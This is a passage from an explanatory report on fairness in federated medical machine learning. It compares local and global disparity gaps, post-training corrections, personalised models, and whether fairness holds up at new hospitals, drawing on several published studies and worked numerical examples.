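
The 65% figure is also the best result across several measures and several ways of dividing the registry. With six sites, the average test set would have about 370 patients, roughly 37 of them with a good outcome, so a few patients could change the gap in true positive rates considerably.

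A penalty at each site is harder to apply to race. For example, the Boston sites with no Hispanic patients could not compare the model's results for that group with its results for others. Li and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that synthetic data might help, though a site would then be correcting its model for patients it has never treated.

### Adjusting decisions after training

In Zhou and Goel's method, each hospital adjusts its own copy of the model for fairness after federated averaging has finished. Each hospital can choose its own fairness measure, without having to send information about race or sex to the server. One version of the method randomly changes some of the model's decisions. For each group, the hospital calculates the probability of keeping a flag and the probability of flagging a patient the model did not flag, so as to minimize errors while satisfying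 equalized odds.

The model in the first section found 80% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. The solution that equalizes these rates with the fewest errors leaves group B's predictions unchanged. In group A, it removes 26% of the flags at random and adds flags to a random 3% of the patients the model did not flag. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. As a result, the hospital misses 40 more ill patients in group A and finds no more in group B.

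The second version retrains only the model's last layer at each hospital, with a fairness penalty. Zhou and Goel tested both versions on heart tracings (ECGs), comparing patients over 60 with younger ones, and on the chest X-rays, comparing men with women. The table gives averages over four artificial sites for the most uneven split.

| Method | ECG: equalized-odds gap (points) | ECG: balanced accuracy | X-ray: equalized-odds gap (points) | X-ray: balanced accuracy |
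|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 34.2 | 79.0% | 6.1 | 84.6% |
| FairFed | 30.8 | 78.0% | 3.1 | 84.0% |
| Random changes to decisions | 4.4 | 68.4% | 3.9 | 84.4% |
| Retrained last layer | 29.9 | 80.3% | 3.7 | 85.0% |

Random changes nearly closed the large gap in the ECG data but made the model much less accurate. At one site, the gap fell from 34.9 to 2.1 points while balanced accuracy fell from 73.4% to 58.1%, which removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Retraining the last layer slightly improved accuracy, but most of the gap remained, and at one site it grew from 36.9 to 40.7 points.

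It is also unclear whether a hospital should want equal error rates by age here. In the ECG data, 77% of patients over 60 had an abnormal tracing, compared with 44% of younger patients. Zhou and Goel say they used the medical data to test the technique on complex inputs, and that ethical and clinical experts would have to decide whether such a correction is appropriate.

Local adjustment requires a hospital to estimate error rates from its own data, which takes enough ill and healthy patients from every group. Hospitals that join a federation because they have few patients from some group are the least likely to have enough.

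### A separate model for each site

Personalised federated learning gives up the idea that every hospital should use the same model. In Ditto, a well-known example, the sites train a shared model w in the usual way, and each site also trains its own model vₖ to minimise

Fₖ(vₖ) + (μ/2) ‖vₖ − w‖²

The first term is the error on the site's own patients. The second grows as the site's model moves away from the shared one. If μ is zero, the site trains only on its own data, and if μ is very large, it ends up with the shared model. The objective does not refer to patient groups, so Ditto can only target site-level fairness.

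The methods described so far were tested on artificially divided or synthetic data. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used medical images from different institutions or devices, and its models outlined organs, blood vessels or tumours. It measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. The table shows the score at the worst-served site and includes FedBN, a method in which each site keeps its own normalisation layers, the parts of the network that adjust for differences such as brightness and contrast.

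| Task | Local-only | Federated averaging | Ditto | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood vessels in the eye | 70.4 | 68.5 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Prostate | 62.3 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| Polyps | 65.4 | 49.7 | 68.1 | 60.2 |
| Cancer in tissue slides | 68.2 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| Breast tumours | 74.6 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 70.6 |
| Pancreas | 16.2 | 34.0 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Heart | 72.0 | 79.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
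| Brain tumours | 76.6 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 77.7 |

Zhu and colleagues single out Ditto as a method that protects underperforming sites, but it beat federated averaging in only three of the eight tasks. Ditto raised the lowest score by 18 points for polyps but lowered it by 19 for the pancreas. FedBN did better than federated averaging in four tasks and slightly worse in the other four.

Local-only training also beat federated averaging in half of the tasks, which helps explain Ditto's uneven results. The benchmark set μ to only 0.001, so each site's model could move far from the shared one. This helped with the polyp images, where federated averaging performed very badly at one site, but hurt with the pancreas scans, where some sites had fewer than 30 scans, too few to train a good model without the other sites. A hospital would therefore have to compare the shared, personalised and local models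 on its own patients before choosing one.

The benchmark has no results by race, sex or age, and personalisation could widen gaps between these groups. In the invented example, 95% of patients at site A belong to the majority. A model adapted to that site's average patient would move towards the majority and could lose what it had learned about the minority from site B.

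## Fairness across the whole network and fairness within each hospital

The fourth premise of the case for federation is that a model which is fair over the whole network is also fair at each hospital. Simple arithmetic shows that this can fail, and so can the reverse. Let tₖ(X) be the true positive rate for group X at hospital k, and let qₖ(X) be the share of group X's ill patients who attend that hospital. Over the whole network, the true positive rate for group X is

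T(X) = Σₖ qₖ(X) tₖ(X)

and the two kinds of gap between groups X and Y are

local gap at hospital k = |tₖ(X) − tₖ(Y)|

global gap = |T(X) − T(Y)|

The table shows three invented networks of two hospitals.

| | Uneven patients | Opposite biases | Reversed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X's cases at hospital 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Group Y's cases at hospital 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Cases found at hospital 1 (X, Y) | 90%, 90% | 90%, 70% | 88%, 92% |
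| Cases found at hospital 2 (X, Y) | 60%, 60% | 70%, 90% | 58%, 62% |
| **Local gap at each hospital** | **0** | **20 points** | **4 points, favouring Y** |
| Cases found in the network (X, Y) | 87%, 63% | 80%, 80% | 85%, 65% |
| **Global gap** | **24 points** | **0** | **20 points, favouring X** |

In the network with uneven patients, neither hospital favours a group, but most of group Y attends the hospital where the model works badly. In the network with opposite biases, the two local gaps cancel out. The last column shows Simpson's paradox, because both hospitals serve group Y slightly better but the network as a whole serves it much worse.

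Rearranging the formula separates the differences within hospitals from the effect of attending different hospitals:

T(X) − T(Y) = Σₖ qₖ(X) [tₖ(X) − tₖ(Y)] + Σₖ [qₖ(X) − qₖ(Y)] tₖ(Y)

For the reversed gap, the part within hospitals is −4 points and the part between hospitals is +24.

Closing one gap can therefore open the other. In the network with uneven patients, a server could close the global gap by raising group Y's rate at hospital 2 to 87% and leaving group X's at 60%, but that would create a local gap of 27 points. Raising both groups at hospital 2 to 90% would close the global gap without creating a local one, but this requires a better model there, not just a different balance between groups. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a training method aimed at local gaps with one aimed at the global gap. Each did much worse on the other gap as the sites' data became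 more different.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give a more general account based on information theory. They measure how much a prediction reveals about a person's group. Let G be the patient's group, F whether the model flags the patient, and H the hospital. The global disparity is the mutual information between G and F, in bits:

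I(G; F) = Σ P(g, f) log₂ [ P(g, f) / (P(g) P(f)) ]

The global disparity, I(G; F), is zero when the model flags every group equally often, which is demographic parity. With two groups of equal size, it reaches its maximum of one bit when the flag reveals the group with certainty. The local disparity, I(G; F | H), is the same quantity calculated at each hospital and averaged, with larger hospitals counting for more, so a small hospital with a large gap hardly affects it.

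Hamman and Dutta split these two quantities into three parts, none of which can be negative:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Their examples are about loans, but they also apply to two hospitals of equal size that use a model to choose patients for a heart scan.

| Type of disparity | Patients | Whom the model flags | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
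| Unique | Half men, half women at both hospitals | Every man and no woman | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 90% women at hospital 1, 90% men at hospital 2 | Everyone at hospital 2, nobody at hospital 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Masked | Half men, half women at both hospitals | Men at hospital 1, women at hospital 2 | 0 | 1 bit |

The redundant example might be harmless in medicine. If hospital 2 is a heart centre and hospital 1 is a maternity clinic, the model may be flagging the right people. To measure equalized odds instead, one does the same calculation separately for ill and healthy patients and averages the results.

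Real models usually show a mixture, which is harder to separate. Hamman and Dutta hold fixed how often the model flags each group overall and how the groups are spread over the hospitals. They then search all the combinations of flags and hospitals that fit those facts for the smallest local disparity. That minimum is the unique part, and subtraction gives the other two.

The researchers applied this to census data split equally between two sites, using a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. Women made up 33% of the people overall, and the researchers varied the share of women at the first site.

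| Women at the first site | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 33% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

The researchers' bound allows a value as small as 0.034 bits to correspond to a difference of up to 29 percentage points in how often men and women get a positive prediction.

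The bottom row needs careful reading. The masked part is large, which suggests that the two sites have opposite biases, as in the heart-scan example. But the figures rule this out. Mutual information obeys the identity

I(G; F) − I(G; F | H) = I(F; H) − I(F; H | G)

In that row the left side is 0.0045 bits, and the published value of I(F; H) is also 0.0045, so I(F; H | G) must be about zero. This means that the rate of positive predictions for men was the same at both sites, as was the rate for women. The model favoured men at both sites, just as it did when women were evenly spread, and only the labels changed. A large masked part is therefore not evidence that biases cancel. To find what to repair, a hospital network would learn more from a plain table of error rates by hospital and group.

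### When one kind of fairness guarantees the other

Hamman and Dutta's theorems are more useful than the labels because they give conditions that a network can check. If every local disparity is zero, the global disparity is zero too, provided there is no redundant part. Either of two conditions is enough to ensure this:

- Every hospital has the same mix of groups.
- The model flags the same share of patients at every hospital.

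For missed diagnoses, the corresponding conditions are that every group's ill patients are split among the hospitals in the same proportions, or that the model has the same true positive rate at every hospital. The network with uneven patients meets neither condition.

Conversely, a global disparity of zero guarantees local fairness only if there is no masked part. An even mix of patients does not ensure this, as the masked example shows. It is enough for flagged patients to have the same mix of groups at every hospital, and for unflagged patients to as well. Once we know whether a patient was flagged, knowing the hospital then gives no further information about the patient's group. Few real networks will meet this condition, because patient demographics commonly differ between institutions, as *FairFedMed* points out.

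Hamman and Dutta also prove that the local disparity cannot exceed the global disparity when the masked part is zero. They state the converse too, that the masked part must be zero if the local disparity is smaller, but the bottom row of their census results is a counterexample.

They also tested the simplest repair, a demographic parity penalty that each site adds to its own training.

| How the census data were divided | Local: before, after | Global: before, after |
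|---|---|---|
| Men and women spread evenly | 0.036, 0.006 | 0.036, 0.006 |
| Women mostly at one site, men at the other | 0.001, 0.011 | 0.043, 0.063 |
| High-earning men and low-earning women at one site, the reverse at the other | 0.176, 0.094 | 0.032, 0.042 |

The penalty worked well only when both sites had the same mix. In the other two cases it raised global disparity, though it nearly halved local disparity in the last one. Hospitals that each correct their own model could therefore make the whole network less fair without noticing.

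### The accuracy cost of closing both gaps

A network can also limit both gaps directly. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, calculate how much accuracy this costs. Their method corrects a model after training, in four steps:

1. The sites train a shared model with federated averaging.
2. Each site reports what share of its patients belong to each group and diagnosis, and how many of them the model classified correctly.
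3. The server calculates the most accurate set of rates that respects the limits, and sends each site its targets.
4. For each group, the site works out how often to keep the model's answer and how often to replace it with a fixed diagnosis.

The third step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Let zₖ(a, d) be the share of patients in group a with diagnosis d at hospital k who get the right answer, and let pₖ(a, d) be such patients' share of the whole network. The server chooses the values of z to

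maximise Σ pₖ(a, d) zₖ(a, d)

subject to, for every diagnosis d,

|zₖ(X, d) − zₖ(Y, d)| ≤ local limit, at every hospital k

|Σₖ qₖ(X, d) zₖ(X, d) − Σₖ qₖ(Y, d) zₖ(Y, d)| ≤ global limit

where qₖ(X, d) is the share of group X's patients with diagnosis d who attend hospital k. The rates must also be reachable by keeping some of the model's answers and replacing others at random. A variant of the program handles demographic parity.

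Duan and colleagues tested it on three datasets. In the first, they predicted income from census data, with two sites divided by whether people have a PhD, and measured demographic parity between men and women. In the second, they predicted public health coverage in 50 American states and compared true positive rates for white and non-white people. In the third, they sorted about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions into four diagnostic classes, with five artificial sites divided by age, and compared correct diagnoses for men and women. Each limit was 0.01 where it applied. The local figures are averages over the sites.

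| Data and limits | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: none | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% |
| Income: both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| Coverage: none | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| Coverage: local only | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| Coverage: global only | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| Coverage: both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |
| Skin: none | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
| Skin: local only | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
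| Skin: global only | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| Skin: both | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

The coverage data show the danger of considering fairness only across the whole network. Limiting only the global gap almost eliminated it, but the average local gap grew by more than half. Limiting both gaps reduced accuracy barely more than limiting one.

The skin results are less encouraging. Accuracy fell by six points, almost entirely because of the local limits. Ordinary moles make up about two thirds of this collection, so a program that called everything a mole would be nearly as accurate as the corrected model. The gaps on new patients were also far above the limit of 0.01, probably because the sites estimated their rates from few patients with the rarer diagnoses.

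A further test on the skin images is consistent with Hamman and Dutta's theory. Duan and colleagues held the local gap at 0.05 and tightened the global limit from 0.3 to 0.05. Accuracy did not fall when every site had the same share of women, but it fell from 71.9% to 70.1% when the share ranged from 10% to 90%. Local fairness brings global fairness with no further loss of accuracy when patients are evenly spread across sites, and the loss grows as the spread becomes more uneven.

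The sites' reports in the second step could reveal something about individual patients, so the researchers also tried adding random noise to the reports, using the income data. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy.

| Correction and noise | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.287 | 0.215 | 84.8% |
| Corrected, no noise | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| Corrected, ε = 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
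| Corrected, ε = 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| Corrected, ε = 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| Corrected, ε = 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |

The best result came from non-medical data without privacy noise, where the local gap fell from 0.287 to 0.019 and the global gap from 0.215 to 0.015. With noise, most of the correction remained. Small hospitals would lose more of it, because the method adds more noise to a site's figures when the site has fewer patients. The noise protects only the figures that sites report, not the parameters they exchange during training.

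The loss of accuracy that Duan and colleagues describe as a minimum is the minimum only for corrections that replace the model's answers at random. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *FedFACT* that the linear program misses the best possible balance between accuracy and fairness. A hospital could often do better by moving the risk score at which the model flags a patient. *LoGoFair* adjusts this cutoff for each group at each hospital, using one correction shared by the network and another specific to the hospital. It always gives the same answer for the same patient, whereas Duan and colleagues' corrected model could give two different answers if a doctor ran it twice. Both methods use the patient's group to make the prediction, and some hospitals may not want race to change a diagnosis so directly.

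Strict limits can also close both gaps by making the model worse, just as Zhou and Goel's random changes could close a single gap. In the network with uneven patients, closing both gaps completely requires the same true positive rate at both hospitals. Suppose each hospital has a false positive rate of 10%. Hospital 2 could raise its true positive rate from 60% to hospital 1's 90% by flagging three quarters of its unflagged patients at random, but it would then flag 78% of its healthy patients. If a fifth of patients are ill, lowering hospital 1's true positive rate to 60% would be more accurate.

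### Brain haemorrhage patients at three locations

*Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* offers a rare medical example with real differences between sites. Its models predict whether treatment for a brain haemorrhage will work, using 47 measurements taken beforehand. The three sites have 560, 1,000 and 1,773 patients, and their racial make-up differs considerably. The paper proposes EquiFL, which adds a demographic parity penalty at each site and lets each site keep part of its model unshared. The table shows the largest difference between any two of five racial groups in how often the model predicts success.

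| Method | Local gap by race | Global gap by race | Local accuracy | Global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.02 | 0.17 | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| FairFed | 0.01 | 0.15 | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| EquiFL | 0.01 | 0.05 | 92.2% | 89.0% |

Under federated averaging, a hospital that checked only its own patients would have found almost no gap, even though the gap across the network was 17 points. This resembles the redundant example, in which groups attend different hospitals and the model's predictions differ between them. The locations differed less by sex, and the gap between the sexes across the network was only 0.023.

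It is much less clear that the 17 points were unfair. The "locations" are three separate studies, ATACH2, MISTIE3 and ERICH, with different treatment protocols. If one treatment worked better than another, an accurate model should predict success more often in that study, and a racial group with more of its patients there would get a higher rate of positive predictions. This would count as a disparity under demographic parity. True positive rates by race would have helped show whether the gap was unfair, but the paper does not give them for these patients.

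The global gap under federated averaging is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than half the size of the gap. The local gap of 0.02 across five racial groups is surprisingly small for sites of this size, and a model could produce it by predicting the same outcome for nearly everyone at a site. EquiFL's local figures come from each site's own version of the model and its global figures from the shared version, so the two columns do not describe a single model.

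### Which gap matters and who can act on it

In *GLOCALFAIR*, Meerza, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that hospitals training a shared model to detect brain tumours should put local gaps first, because a patient is treated at one hospital. If the model misses tumours in more women than men at one hospital and in more men than women at another, the totals can be equal across the network while patients at both hospitals are still treated unequally.

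The case for measuring the global gap is that unequal quality between hospitals is itself a disparity. Where patients live and what insurance they have often leave them little choice of hospital. Hamman and Dutta give the example of one hospital that serves mainly White patients and another that serves mainly Black patients. If the model works well only at the first, most Black patients get worse service, but a report that listed only local gaps would not show this disparity.

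Federated training may help with this problem. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated joint training by four hospitals, using a variant of federated averaging that keeps each site's model close to the shared one. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points at the largest hospital, which had 242 patients. It rose by 8.4 points at the smallest, which had 98, though that gain amounts to at most eight more patients classified correctly. The standard deviation of accuracy across hospitals fell from 3.2 to 1.4 points.

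Both arguments seem right, but the two kinds of gap need different fixes. A gap within one hospital means something about the model, the data or the care there works worse for one group. A gap across the network, with no gaps within hospitals, means one group gets more of its care at hospitals where the model works badly. Lowering the cutoff for that group everywhere would treat the second problem like the first and introduce unequal treatment at hospitals that had none.

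A hospital with enough patients from each group can measure the gap between them at its own site, then change its cutoff, retrain part of the model or stop using it. The 2024 American anti-discrimination rule gives hospitals that receive federal funds a legal reason to measure this gap. Duan and colleagues write that the law requires a network to be fair to everyone it serves, but the House of Representatives bill they cite never became law.

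No single hospital can measure the global gap on its own, and some can do almost nothing to reduce it. In the network with uneven patients, hospital 1 would reduce the 24-point gap by only one point even if it found every ill patient in group Y. Whoever coordinates the training can calculate the gap if each hospital reports how many ill patients it has in each group and how many of them were flagged. The coordinator can also choose a training method that gives hospital 2 a better model. If the problem is an old scanner or too few staff to follow up flags, it is up to the hospital's funders to fix it.

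## Whether a fair model stays fair at a new hospital

The fourth premise of the case for federation also applies to hospitals that took no part in training. A network can correct fairness gaps at its own sites because it has their patients' outcomes. It has no outcomes from a new hospital, so the developers depend on the model staying fair there.

### Three ways a closed gap can reopen

A new hospital can differ from the training sites in its patient mix, its disease rates, and how medical findings relate to the recorded label. In each invented example below, the model serves groups X and Y equally well at the training sites.

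| What differs at the new hospital | Measure | Training sites, both groups | New hospital, group X | New hospital, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Cases found | 70% | 82% | 62% |
| Disease rate | Flags that are right | 67% | 67% | 30% |
| Findings and label | Cases found | 80% | 80% | 50% |

In the patient-mix example, the model finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. At the training sites, half of each group's cases are severe, so the true positive rate is 70% for both. At the new hospital, 80% of group X's cases are severe but only 30% of group Y's, perhaps because a screening programme detects group Y's cases early. The true positive rate is therefore 82% for group X and 62% for group Y. Having more patients from group Y would not by itself cause this gap, because each group's rate is calculated only from that group's patients.

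In the disease-rate example, the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for both groups at every hospital. The disease affects 20% of each group at the training sites, but only 5% of group Y at the new hospital. Equalized odds still holds there, but calibration fails. If half the patients with a risk score of 50% were ill at the training sites, only about 17% of group Y's patients with that score would be ill at the new hospital. *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology*, a review of models for cancer patients, warns that calibration can get much worse when disease rates, treatment or monitoring differ between institutions.

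In the last example, the model flags everyone with a shadow on the X-ray. Doctors at the training sites recorded 100 pneumonia cases in each group, and 80 of each group's cases had a shadow. Doctors at the new hospital see similar patients, but they also record pneumonia in 60 patients from group Y who have a cough, a fever and a clear X-ray. The model now finds 80 of group Y's 160 recorded cases. If those 60 patients really have pneumonia, the gap also existed at the training sites but didn't show in their labels. If they don't, the new hospital's labels are wrong and the model is no less fair than before.

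Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give a condition under which a gap in equalized odds stays the same. Patients of the same group with the same diagnosis must have the same distribution of inputs in both places:

P(inputs | diagnosis, group, training sites) = P(inputs | diagnosis, group, new hospital)

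The disease-rate example meets this condition and the other two do not.

### Skin conditions in Colombia and heart patients in Boston

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from an American service that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. They tested it on new American cases and on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the model's top three.

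| Age | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% |

The age gap grew from 1 point to 13, while the gap between the sexes stayed at about 1 point. At skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, the age gap was 21 points. A developer could not have predicted age gaps this large from the American results.

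To find the cause, the researchers compared the American and Colombian data one variable at a time, after reweighting patients to match on the variables that influence it. The Colombian patients were older. Between the two datasets, patients of the same age and sex had different skin conditions, and photographs of the same condition in similar patients also differed. Most methods for keeping a model fair in a new place assume that only one of these three parts of the data changes, but here all three did.

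Their second test used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They trained a model on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general units to predict who would stay more than three days, and tested it on another 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. They then corrected its predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units.

| | General units | Cardiac units |
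|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap by age, before correction | 7 points | 7 points |
| Accuracy gap by age, after correction | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized-odds gap by age, after correction | almost 0 | 0.16 (up from 0.05) |

The correction made the model less fair in another part of the same hospital, partly because the original model's errors followed a different pattern there. The original model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units but relatively well in the cardiac units, so a correction designed for the general units adjusted it in the wrong direction for the cardiac units.

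### Chest X-rays from outside collections

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined the same question on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together). They then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Only the California collection recorded race, so all the results by race from outside Boston come from there.

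The researchers used the frozen-features test to look for shortcuts. Models that encoded group membership more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the examples they report. They then tried several remedies. Some gave extra weight to under-represented or badly served groups. Others, including DANN, used adversarial debiasing, as Poulain and colleagues did.

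These remedies worked in Boston. Ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults, and the best corrected models closed it with a similar AUC. However, models with smaller gaps between groups in how often they wrongly cleared sick patients had larger gaps in calibration.

Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC on the outside data, but their fairness on that data was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the fairness gaps between age groups in Boston and outside had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, the correlation for groups defined by race and sex was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one. The researchers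 chose a separate flagging cutoff for each dataset, but this did not prevent these failures.

They explain the change by splitting the outside gap into parts:

gap at new site = gap at home + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One model, trained in California, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A small gap at the training site doesn't indicate how much worse a model will perform for each group at a new one. Chance probably matters too, because the model with the smallest gap out of hundreds will owe that result partly to luck that won't carry over to a new hospital.

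The researchers then looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original data. They kept models with a satisfactory AUC and compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about group membership led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the methods for reducing bias, DANN did best.

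The published p-value for the better rule, about 10⁻⁹³, greatly overstates the evidence. A rank test on 42 results per rule cannot produce a value that small, so the test seems to have counted 1,000 random resamples as separate observations. The 42 combinations also share models and datasets, so they are not independent. The rule is worth trying, but it does not guarantee that a model will stay fair at a new hospital.

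### What newer studies add

Later work casts doubt on the idea that weak encoding means fairness. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added small trainable parts to the frozen foundation model Rad-DINO. When the added part used only the early layers, Black patients could be identified from its features with an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.951 for the late layers. Yet the early-layer version had the largest differences in performance between groups. Kim and colleagues, in their study of patient characteristics, also found that the models relying most on race did not have the largest gaps. Neither result directly refutes the selection rule, since Gupta and colleagues tested only on the Boston collection and measured AUC instead of missed diagnoses.

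Equipment may matter more than demographics in some cases. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared a brain-scan model's results by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer, using patients from NYU Langone in New York. Performance was broadly similar across most groups, but differed mainly between scanner makes for two types of scan. Siemens scanners dominated the training data. The model could therefore perform worse for all patients at a hospital with other scanners, which would widen the global gap if one group mostly goes there.

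Foundation models, too, can have small gaps between groups because they work badly for everyone. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct. One model, GLoRIA, scored between 47% and 51% across groups defined by age and sex. MedCLIP was much less equal, scoring 71% for young men and 52% for young women, but it still did better for young women than GLoRIA did for any group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several models that write X-ray reports also had small gaps but produced poor reports.

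### Whether training on more sites helps

The natural test is to train on every site but one, measure each group's results at the site left out, and repeat for every site. Comparing networks of different sizes would show whether adding sites helps. Very few studies seem to do this and report results by group.

Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the American ones, roughly doubling the training data, and tested the new model in Colombia. Overall accuracy there moved closer to accuracy on the training sources. But the gap between age groups in how often the model's first answer was right barely changed, from about 11.5 points to 11.4. They added only one source, skin cancer clinics whose patients differed greatly from the Colombian ones, but the result shows that a larger and more varied training set can leave a gap almost unchanged.

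In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied 12 American hospitals, each with over 2,000 intensive-care stays. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, then added 1,000 from another hospital. The table shows the average change in accuracy at the original hospital, in percentage points, for each source of added patients.

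| Source added | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

At one hospital, every added data source improved accuracy for Black and White patients, but nearly all of them lowered it for the "other" group. Sources with more patients from a group, a higher share of them, or patients who looked most similar did not reliably help that group. This weakens the second premise of the case for federation, because another site's data on the right group may not be useful.

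Accuracy for a group improved when the added data brought the share of its patients predicted to have the outcome closer to the share who had it. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 30% of a group in which 10% die must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. A hospital also needs outcomes for its own patients to calculate the gap between the two shares. Because the original hospital always contributed training data, the experiment does not test how a model performs at a hospital outside the network.

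*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) at outside sites, and that training on several centres improved performance there. Small groups may share in this improvement, but the results cover patients overall, so they can't confirm it. Researchers often don't check how models perform for different groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on heart disease and COVID-19 models and found none that evaluated a fairness measure.

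*Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* has a design that others could copy. Its researchers excluded one urban hospital from model development, then used 630,000 visits there to assess the model's ranking and calibration by age, sex, race and ethnicity. A sample that large can include enough patients from small groups to assess the model in those groups. But the hospital belonged to the same health system as the training sites, so its records were probably more like the training data than an unrelated hospital's would be.

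### Adjusting the model at a new hospital

A fair model may not stay fair at a new hospital, so the hospital has to check it and perhaps adjust it. The figures below are for one group and assume that the hospital adjusts the model for each group separately.

| Adjustment | What it can repair | Labelled patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration by a single shift | Risk scores that are all too high or too low | About 100 ill patients to estimate the disease rate to within a fifth of its value |
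| New cutoff | Too many missed cases, in exchange for more false alarms | 62 ill patients to measure a true positive rate near 80% to within 10 points; 246 to within 5 |
| Retuning | A changed relation between findings and label | Often hundreds or thousands of ill patients, depending on how much of the model changes |

The simplest form of recalibration adds a constant to every patient's log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), where r is the risk score. In the disease-rate example, adding −1.56 for group Y turns a score of 50% into the correct 17%. When the disease is uncommon, the relative margin of error for the disease rate is roughly 1.96/√d, where d is the number of ill patients, or about 20% for 100 ill patients. But if the hospital keeps one cutoff for everyone, lowering group Y's scores means flagging fewer of its ill patients, so equalized odds, which held before the recalibration, would no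 longer hold.

For a new cutoff, the number of ill patients needed to measure a true positive rate p with a margin of error m is approximately

n = p(1 − p)(1.96 / m)²

If 10% of a group is ill, finding 246 ill patients requires known outcomes for about 2,460 patients. The hospital also needs healthy patients, who are usually easier to find, to learn how many more false alarms the new cutoff will cause.

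Retuning needs the most data because it estimates more numbers. A traditional rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten ill patients per coefficient, or 200 for a formula with 20 inputs. The simplest version of Rad-DINO that Gupta and colleagues tested has 768 inputs to its last layer, which would mean 7,680 ill patients. Developers can manage with fewer by limiting how far the coefficients move, but no single number is safe for every model. If the new hospital's labels are wrong, retuning will also build the error into the model.

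Results from local adjustment are mixed. Tan and colleagues recalibrated their models with 200 patients, using one curve for all groups. With the worst added source, the change in accuracy went from −3.4 points to +1.2 for White patients, from −4.1 to −5.9 for Black patients, and from −3.4 to −13.0 for the "other" group. They conclude that calibration gives better worst-case results on average, but their figures show this only for White patients. A likely reason is that White patients were the majority at most of the hospitals. At a hospital where 5% of patients are in the "other" group, a sample of 200 would include about ten of them.

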